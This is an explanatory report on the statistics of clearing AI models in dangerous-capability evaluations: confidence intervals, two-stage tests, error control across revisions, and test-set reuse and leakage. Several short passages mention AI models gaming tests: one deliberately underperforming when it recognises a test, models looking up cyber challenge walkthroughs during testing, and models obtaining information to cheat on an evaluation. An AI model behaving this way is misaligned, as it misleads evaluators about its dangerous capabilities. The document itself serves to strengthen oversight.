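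If a model fails every task, the standard error is zero, however few tasks there are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise this reliance on the central limit theorem. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 independent questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. In a separate simulation with grouped questions, clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely when there were few questions. Resampling doesn't help when the model fails every task, because every resample also contains only failures.

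For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or Wilson's approximate interval, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. Their preference makes sense for reporting a benchmark score, but a developer that has promised a 5% limit on false clearance should use the exact interval. Wilson's one-sided limit would clear a model after 52 clean tasks, which a model at the threshold achieves 6.9% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also favour Bayesian methods for grouped questions, because these can model the differences between groups directly. With few successes, however, the result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about those differences.

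The evaluator can avoid estimating the correlation by treating each task as one trial, for example by counting it as solved if any of its ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on at least 5% of attempts must solve at least 5% of tasks, so the exact test on 60 tasks remains valid, and a clean record gives a p-value of 0.046. This suits a threat in which an attacker can keep trying. But a model with a 1% chance on every attempt would solve 9.6% of tasks within ten attempts, and would almost never have a clean record.

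If the danger threshold applies to single attempts, the evaluator can use each task's average score, z, in the running product. The multiplier for a task is then 1.042(1 − z) + 0.2z. Its expected value is at most 1 for a dangerous model, however strongly the attempts at that task are correlated. One success in ten attempts multiplies the evidence by 0.96, while a success on a task's only attempt multiplies it by 0.2. With ten attempts per task, a model with a 1% chance of success on every attempt would be cleared after about 92 tasks on average, instead of 122 with one attempt per task. The total number of attempts would be much higher, so this method is best suited to evaluations where new tasks are hard to create and extra attempts are easy to run.

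### Between the two stages

Combination tests need a second-stage p-value that stays valid given the first-stage result. Brannath and Fischer write this condition as

P(p2 ≤ u | p1) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1,

if the model is dangerous. New, randomly drawn tasks meet this condition even if the evaluator chooses their number after seeing p1.

If the second stage repeats the first, so that p2 equals p1, Fisher's product test clears the model whenever p1² is at most 0.0087, which means p1 is at most 0.093. The chance of false clearance therefore rises from 5% to 9.3%. With the inverse-normal rule and equal weights, it rises to 12.2%. These figures assume p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. Under Fisher's rule, running the same 110 all-or-nothing tasks twice would clear a model at the threshold in 8.3% of cases.

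Evaluators might reuse some first-stage tasks or templates in the second stage. To prevent this, they can divide the task pool at random before the first stage and keep the second part sealed, with all versions of a template in the same part. A single division has to cover every capability, because if a first-stage cyber task reappears as a second-stage autonomy task, the two stages are no longer independent for the hypothesis that the model is dangerous in both areas.

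The two stages may also share a grader. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault in the grading software marks every attempt as a failure. If both stages use this software, the chance of false clearance for one capability can reach 14.5%. If a different, reliable grader marks the second stage, a faulty first stage of 60 tasks gives a p-value of 0.046, and the model must still pass a second test that a dangerous model passes at most 18.9% of the time. The overall chance of false clearance is then at most 6.4%. Checking a random sample of the software's verdicts by hand could reveal the fault before either stage's results are used.

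Prompting methods are probably the hardest to separate, because the same staff often develop them for both stages. Suppose the methods bring out only half of the model's real success rate, and the evaluator uses Fisher's product test, always running the fewest second-stage tasks that could clear the model. If both stages use these methods, a model at the threshold passes about 20% of the time. If experts bring out its full ability in the second stage, it passes 6% of the time, which is still above 5% because the first-stage p-value is too low.

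An evaluator who distrusts the first stage can ignore its p-value and require the second stage to pass at the full 5% level. The first stage may then guide the choice of tests or end the evaluation without clearance, but it cannot count toward clearing the model. This rule is a valid conditional error function, fixed at 5% for every first-stage result.

If the second stage cannot be made independent, other methods allow for any dependence, provided that each stage is valid by itself and the evaluator fixes the second test in advance. The evaluator can split the error allowance, average the p-values and double the result, or average e-values. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes doubling the average p-value as quite conservative and often weaker than Bonferroni's correction unless the p-values are very highly correlated. The table shows what each method would require for biology alone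 after 60 clean first-stage tasks.

| Method | Clean second-stage tasks needed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Running product | 13 | Both stages sound, new tasks in stage two |
| Fisher's product test | 33 | Both stages sound, new tasks in stage two |
| Second stage alone at 5% | 59 | Stage two sound, with new tasks |
| Equal alpha split | 72 | Each stage sound by itself |
| Average of e-values | 81 | Each stage sound by itself |
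| Average of p-values, doubled | 108 | Each stage sound by itself |

New automated tasks are usually cheaper than the extra tasks these methods need. When an expensive expert test has to reuse material, the equal split is the cheapest method that allows for any kind of dependence. None of these methods helps if a shared grader or weak prompts make both p-values too low.

### One capability in several environments

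An evaluator may also need to test a single capability in several environments, such as different languages or threat scenarios. A low success rate in one environment is little evidence about the rate in another unless the two share tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate a model's performance in all of the environments at once.

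If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately. Clearing a model at the 5% threshold in ten such environments would take 59 clean tasks in each, or 590 in total, even under the all-must-pass rule. If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw tasks from one mixture, q, and use each result for several environments. To estimate performance in one environment, the evaluator weights each task by its probability in that environment divided by its probability in q.

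The saving depends on how well a single mixture can cover every environment. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-radius, V. For each mixture, they find the environment whose task frequencies differ most from it, as measured by the χ² divergence, and V is the smallest value that any mixture can achieve for this worst case. To estimate every success rate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are that close, the number of tests they need is at most proportional to

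(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

For ten environments with no overlap, 1 + V is 10. If half of the tasks in each environment come from a common core and the rest are unique to that environment, the best mixture reduces 1 + V to 4.3. If 90% come from the core, the best mixture reduces it to 1.5. The formula omits a constant, so it can show how the number of tasks needed grows but not the exact number.

The estimates for different environments are correlated because they use the same results. The proof handles this by adding up the environments' chances of error, as Bonferroni's correction does, which is where the log m comes from. Wu and colleagues prove that some dependence on log m is unavoidable, even when the environments overlap heavily and the evaluator chooses each task after seeing earlier results. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for many natural methods if no environment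 puts much more weight on very rare tasks than the evaluator's mixture does. Whether this second result holds without that condition is an open question.

These results concern average performance. Showing that a model never produces a dangerous answer, or does so on only a handful of inputs, is much harder, because the model could fail on a small set of inputs that nobody tries. Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, simple programs that turn a string of n bits into a yes or no. They compare a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a randomly placed run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. If the number of queries times 2M + 1 is at most a quarter of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, an evaluator has at least a 75% chance of missing the run, and so cannot reliably estimate the number of failures to within M. With 40-bit inputs and an M of 1,000, even 137 million queries would be too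 few.

They expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. Some restricted classes of program are easier to check. A parity function, for example, reports whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. One that checks the wrong bits gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it. Nobody has shown that language models have a comparable structure that would rule out rare, hidden failures.

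Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone certifying a capability state which assumptions about the tasks the guarantee depends on. For the biology test, the developer would have to say which scenarios the 60 tasks came from and in what proportions. If the tasks were all about known pathogens, the model's failure on every one would put no upper limit on its success rate at designing new pathogens.

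## Whether the guarantees survive reused tests and revised models

Suppose the developer in the running example retrains its model and gives the new version the same 60 biology tasks. The p-value formula assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks independently of the model. This was true for the first version but may not be for the second, because the developer knew the first version's score when it retrained the model. The tasks may even have been in the new version's training data.

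### Two ways a test set wears out

The first problem is feedback, because a developer that sees test scores can use them to choose training changes, move the danger threshold, or pick a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. Suppose a developer has five checkpoints, each of which can do exactly 5% of biology tasks, though not the same ones, and it releases one that fails all 60 test tasks. Each checkpoint has a 4.6% chance of failing them all, so the chance that at least one of the five does is 21%.

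Knowing which tasks the model solved makes this worse. If the model solved three of the 60 and the developer trained it to refuse those three, it would pass the same test next time, even though its success rate on the rest of the pool would be almost the same. A developer could do this in good faith, since training a model to refuse dangerous tasks it has solved is a natural way to make it safer.

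Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that hiding the test set does not prevent this, because choosing a model by its scores is enough to make the choice depend on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by simulating an analyst working on data with random labels, which no classifier could predict correctly more than half the time. The analyst used 10,000 held-out examples to check which attributes seemed to predict the label, then built a classifier from 500 of those attributes. Its measured accuracy on the same 10,000 examples was over 63%.

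The second problem is leakage, where test items enter the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and solution write-ups, fine-tuning data that resembles the test, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Filters that search for matching strings of words can miss paraphrases.

Statistical corrections can account for feedback, because an evaluator can limit and count the choices that earlier results could have influenced. They can't account for leakage, because a model that trained on the tasks may have a different success rate on them than on the rest of the pool, and a stricter limit does not remove that difference.

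Leakage and feedback also tend to cause opposite errors. A model that has memorised solutions looks more capable, so leakage mainly causes false alarms. Feedback mainly causes false clearances, because a developer who wants to release a model has reason to prefer changes that lower its danger scores. Leakage can cause a false clearance too, for example if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

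Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is fairly reassuring about feedback from reused tests. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. They also cite studies that rebuilt image benchmarks with fresh data, where absolute accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress largely held up. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews possible reasons, including evidence that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. But clearing a model depends on its absolute success rate, so a shift in accuracy could change the decision even if the rankings stay the same.

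Another common explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which reveals little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores. For k submissions and a fixed number of scores, the test set needs to grow only with log k. In the worst case, once the number of scores grows like log k, the test set must grow with √k. They attacked four language-model benchmarks, sending thousands of submissions to each. The attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials with feedback on the overall score alone, and in 95% with feedback on individual tasks. They do not establish how often this happens in ordinary development.

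### Which tests belong to one family

The risk of a false clearance grows with each new version, even if the evaluator uses fresh tasks. If ten versions are all at the danger threshold, and the evaluator tests each independently with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one false clearance is 40%, the same as for ten capabilities of one model.

Reusing the tasks can lower the chance of at least one false clearance without making the evaluation safer. If all ten versions solve exactly the same tasks in the pool, they pass or fail a reused 60-task test together. The chance is then only 4.6%, but when a false clearance happens, the evaluator wrongly clears all ten versions.

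The evaluator has to decide which tests the 5% limit should cover. The table shows how this choice affects a Bonferroni correction. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true success rate of 1% fails every task and so is cleared.

| Family | Tests | Limit for each | Clean tasks needed | Chance that a 1% model passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capability of one model | 1 | 5% | 59 | 55% |
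| Three capabilities of one model | 3 | 1.67% | 80 | 45% |
| Three capabilities in ten versions | 30 | 0.167% | 125 | 28% |
| Three capabilities in 100 models | 300 | 0.0167% | 170 | 18% |

The case for treating each model separately is that each release is a separate decision with its own protections. Testing another model last year does not weaken the evidence about this one. Niehaus and colleagues point out that the FDA would approve almost nothing if it tried to avoid ever making a mistake, and the same applies to AI developers. The 40% figure is also for an unlikely series of models, since capabilities usually rise. If the success rate rose by one percentage point per version, from 5% to 14%, and each version were tested on 60 fresh tasks, the chance of at least one false clearance would be about 9%.

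Grouping all versions of a model makes more sense when the developer revises a model because it failed, since each revision is then another attempt at the same release. It also makes sense when a clearance carries over to later versions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government agencies require reassessment after a model's performance changes materially. This is good advice, but a reassessment that can lift restrictions gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

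Platform trials in medicine are a close parallel. New treatments join these trials over time, and researchers compare them with a shared control group. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, treat all the treatments on a platform as one family. They note that trials meant to confirm a treatment's effect usually have to control the familywise error rate.

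The widest option is to apply one limit to a developer's whole programme. The public has an interest in whether a company ever releases a dangerous model without safeguards, whatever the model is called. But a programme-wide limit would make the verdict on one model depend on tests of unrelated models, and a company with many products would face stricter limits for each model than a rival with one.

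A reasonable compromise is to apply the 5% limit to each line of successive versions and publish the sum of all the allowances used across the programme. If each test is valid, the expected number of false clearances is at most that sum. For example, thirty tests at 5% each would produce at most 1.5 false clearances on average.

### Allowances for an open-ended series

A developer doesn't know how many versions it will eventually test, so it can't simply divide alpha by their number. Alpha-spending gives test i the allowance

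α_i = alpha × γ_i, where the γ_i add up to at most 1.

With γ_i = 1/[i(i + 1)], the first model is tested at the 2.5% level and needs 72 clean tasks, while the tenth is tested at the 0.045% level and needs 151. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that this allocation controls the familywise error rate however the p-values depend on one another. But each p-value must still be valid on its own, and feedback from a reused test set can make it invalid.

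Alpha-spending has low power because the allowances keep shrinking. *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control* (2023) describes alpha-spending as conservative. Tian and Ramdas proposed a more powerful rule, ADDIS-Spending, in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). It moves to the next, smaller γ only after an inconclusive p-value, meaning one between two limits, λ and τ. With λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, a model that looks clearly harmless or clearly dangerous does not reduce the next model's allowance, but every allowance is multiplied by τ − λ, which is 0.6.

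Yao and colleagues extend this rule to tests with several stages, as a developer needs if each new model may require a second stage. A test that is still running reduces the allowance for later tests until it reaches a decision, and its allowance can rise as earlier tests finish.

The proof requires independent tests, but sharing a control group makes the tests dependent. In simulations with 20 treatments, the error rate still stayed below 5% with λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. It reached 8.7% with λ = 0.5, τ = 1 and all the treatments tested at the same time. With 15 planned treatments, the new method had less power than a Bonferroni correction with the same interim looks when only 20% of the treatments worked (51% compared with 58%), and more power when 80% worked (65% compared with 59%).

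Developers should be cautious about using this rule with few tasks, because its proof assumes that p-values are evenly spread, with 60% between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model at the threshold is tested on 60 tasks, only 46% fall in that range, so the rule would reduce later allowances less often than the proof requires. Plain alpha-spending does not have this problem.

*Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking* (Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman, 2021) lets the analyst use a masked version of each p-value to decide which hypotheses to drop. The method uses the hidden part to control the familywise error rate. It also requires independent p-values from the true null hypotheses, which a reused test set does not generally provide.

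### Revealing less about the test set

If an evaluator must reuse tasks, the remedy for feedback is to tell the developer less. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout does this with an algorithm called Thresholdout. For a capability evaluation, the developer would have a set of practice tasks to use freely, and the algorithm would guard a second, sealed set. When the developer asks for a model's success rate:

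1. The algorithm calculates the rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns only the practice rate.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the practice tasks give the right answer, the developer learns almost nothing about the sealed ones. The number of questions the developer can ask can grow exponentially with the number of sealed tasks, provided the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of sealed tasks. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

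However, the guarantee requires far more tasks than any expert could write. The formula in the proof requires about 16 million sealed tasks to keep ten answers within 2.5 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not intended for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings with 10,000 held-out examples. But a developer that used looser settings would lose the proven guarantee.

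Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, simplify the idea by releasing only whether a hypothesis passed. If an analyst tests up to s hypotheses, each with an error of at most p, and stops after k have passed, the chance of any false pass is at most

s^k × p.

The reason is easiest to see when the developer stops at the first clearance. Every earlier answer was then a refusal, so the developer could have listed in advance which model it would submit first, after one refusal, after two, and so on. The list has only s models, and their chances of error add up to at most s × p. For ten attempts and a total limit of 5%, each attempt can have at most a 0.5% chance of error, which requires 104 clean tasks. The evaluator can use the same 104 tasks every time.

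This trade-off is well worth making when new tasks are expensive, but it conflicts with developers' practice of publishing scores and having staff read transcripts to find faults in the test. A developer could let its staff study the practice tasks and have a separate team or an outside organisation hold the sealed ones. Nakkiran and Błasiok similarly suggest that scientific journals could hold researchers' sealed data and answer only yes or no.

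### Approving one revision after another

Developers usually seek clearance more than once. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) addresses repeated clearance in medical software, where a company may want to update a prediction model many times but has only one good test set. Its procedure also reveals only whether each update passed.

The possible histories form a tree. Each update may depend on which earlier ones passed, so there is one possible first update, two possible second updates, four possible third updates, and 2^T − 1 in all for a sequence of T updates. If the company's choices depend on the test data only through these pass-or-fail verdicts, the data have no other influence on the model at each branch, so its p-value is valid. Controlling the familywise error rate over the whole tree therefore covers whichever path the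 company takes.

For ten versions of an AI model, the tree has 1,023 branches, and a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of error on each to about 0.005%. An evaluator could meet this limit with 403 tasks and up to five successes allowed, which would clear a model with a true success rate of 1% about 78% of the time. Using a fresh set of tasks for each version, with the same total error, would require writing 216 tasks per version, or 2,160 in all. Each set would allow up to three successes and clear the same model about 83% of the time.

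Feng and colleagues improve on Bonferroni in three ways:

- **Recycling.** When an update passes, its share of alpha moves to later tests, as in the graphs of Bretz and colleagues. With three updates and seven branches, the first limit is 0.7%. If each test passes its whole share to the next, the limit rises to 1.4% after one approval and 2.1% after two.
- **Correlation between tested updates.** After each approval, the procedure treats the updates up to and including the next approval as a fixed sequence. Similar updates tend to make the same errors, so the procedure can relax their limits.
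- **A plan written in advance.** The company specifies how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The procedure evaluates these hypothetical updates without revealing their scores. The closer the real updates stay to the plan, the looser their limits become. If the company followed the plan exactly, the correction would need to cover roughly T updates instead of the whole tree.

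In one simulation, a developer made 50 updates to a model and tried to overfit a test set of 100 observations. The original model was already the best possible, so every update was unacceptable. Testing each update at the 10% level without correction led to at least one approval in 75% of runs. The corrected procedures kept this rate to the intended 10%.

A second simulation tested power, with 800 observations and up to 15 updates that were mostly beneficial. On average, Bonferroni approved 2 updates, recycling alone 4.5, the fixed-sequence method 5 and the method with a written plan 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order when Feng and colleagues predicted dangerously low blood pressure in intensive-care patients, with 500 admissions as the test set, but the differences were smaller.

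Clearing a dangerous capability differs from approving these updates. Feng and colleagues mainly test whether an update predicts better than the original model, whereas an evaluator must show that a success rate is below a fixed threshold. Their test patients are drawn at random from the population the software will serve, but capability tasks are only proxies for a threat. Their correlation methods also need estimates of how similarly two versions behave. With only a few successes, these are as hard to estimate as the correlation between capabilities. The tree and the recycling rule apply directly to capability tests, but the gains from correlation may not carry over.

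Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change on one benchmark. Their procedure, REUSE, does not need to know the number of rounds in advance. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets the allowance

δ = alpha × w_t × v_p / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

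where w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. The term C(t − 1, p) × K^p counts the possible histories, and the remaining K covers the choice among the current candidates. In experiments with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, as many as 20.7% of promotions under other methods were false, compared with none under REUSE. The final systems performed almost as well as the best alternatives.

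The same allocation could limit false clearances, but it would require many clean tasks. After three clearances, the tenth version of a model would have an allowance of about one in 3.7 million and would need 295 clean tasks. If the developer had committed to exactly ten versions, the equal division over 1,023 branches would require 194.

Sun and colleagues assume that the proposer learns only the promotion decisions and that the evaluation set is independent of the development data and the initial system. An evaluator can enforce the first assumption by withholding scores. Leakage violates the second, and the guarantee then fails no matter how small the allowances are.

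### Leaked and private test items

Test questions now leak into training data often enough that evaluators cannot assume a public test is uncontaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the initial stage of training, could reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

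*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave leaked examples no credit, which lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard but dangerous in a capability test, because counting leaked tasks as failures would make the model look safer. The evaluator should remove and replace leaked tasks whether or not the model solved them.

Removing only the tasks that the model solved would also favour clearance. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 tasks and may discard one solved task as leaked. The remaining 59 are just enough to clear the model if it solved none of them. A model at the threshold would solve at most one of the 60 tasks, and so be cleared, 19% of the time. Staff who check for leaks should therefore not know which tasks the model solved.

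Models can also find answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination" and has seen models look up cyber challenge walkthroughs online. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had obtained information that helped them cheat on an evaluation.

Some testers keep their tasks private. In its 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand. DeepSeek's own report had shown the model competing with leading US models, but CAISI found that it did worse on some tests missing from that report, including a semi-private reasoning test, a held-out software engineering test and a cyber test. Leakage could explain the gap, but so could DeepSeek choosing benchmarks that favoured its model.

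Many evaluations still rely partly on public material. CAISI used a small set of public and private benchmarks, including ExploitBench, for its preliminary evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. OpenAI had already worried about leakage with ExploitBench.

Developers can adapt to a test set without seeing its items if they see their models' scores. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data, but it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. By early December 2026 it had published reports on 78 models. Adjusting the next model in response to these scores is an ordinary way to improve safety, but it makes the next score weaker evidence than the first.

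### What fresh second-stage tasks repair

New tasks that the developer has never seen solve both problems for the second stage. Even if the developer chose the model because of its scores on an old test, the new tasks are independent of that choice. The evaluator can therefore treat the old test like any other untrustworthy first stage and rely on the second stage alone. This keeps the chance of false clearance for that model within the 5% limit.

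The limit no longer holds if the evaluator also counts the old results. The table shows the effect for biology alone, assuming previous feedback has made the model certain to fail all 60 old tasks while its true success rate is still 5%.

| Use of the old first stage | Clean new tasks needed | Chance that the model fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 59 | 5% |
| Fisher's product test | 33 | 18% |
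| Inverse-normal rule, equal weights | 27 | 25% |
| Running product | 13 | 51% |

The methods that save the most new tasks are the most vulnerable because they rely most heavily on the first stage.

A fresh second stage also doesn't protect users from a model that the developer releases after the first stage. Suppose the developer runs the five checkpoints described earlier on the old tasks, releases any that passes, and sends one to a fresh second stage only if all five fail. The first stage alone wrongly clears a checkpoint 21% of the time, and the second stage raises the total to 25%.

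Fresh tasks do not help if the developer moved the danger threshold after seeing earlier scores, or if staff tuned prompts to the old tasks and those prompts work poorly on new ones. Once the developer has seen the second-stage results, those tasks are also no longer fresh for its next model. Testing ten versions with fresh tasks each time would take 590 new biology tasks, and the chance of wrongly clearing at least one could still reach 40%.
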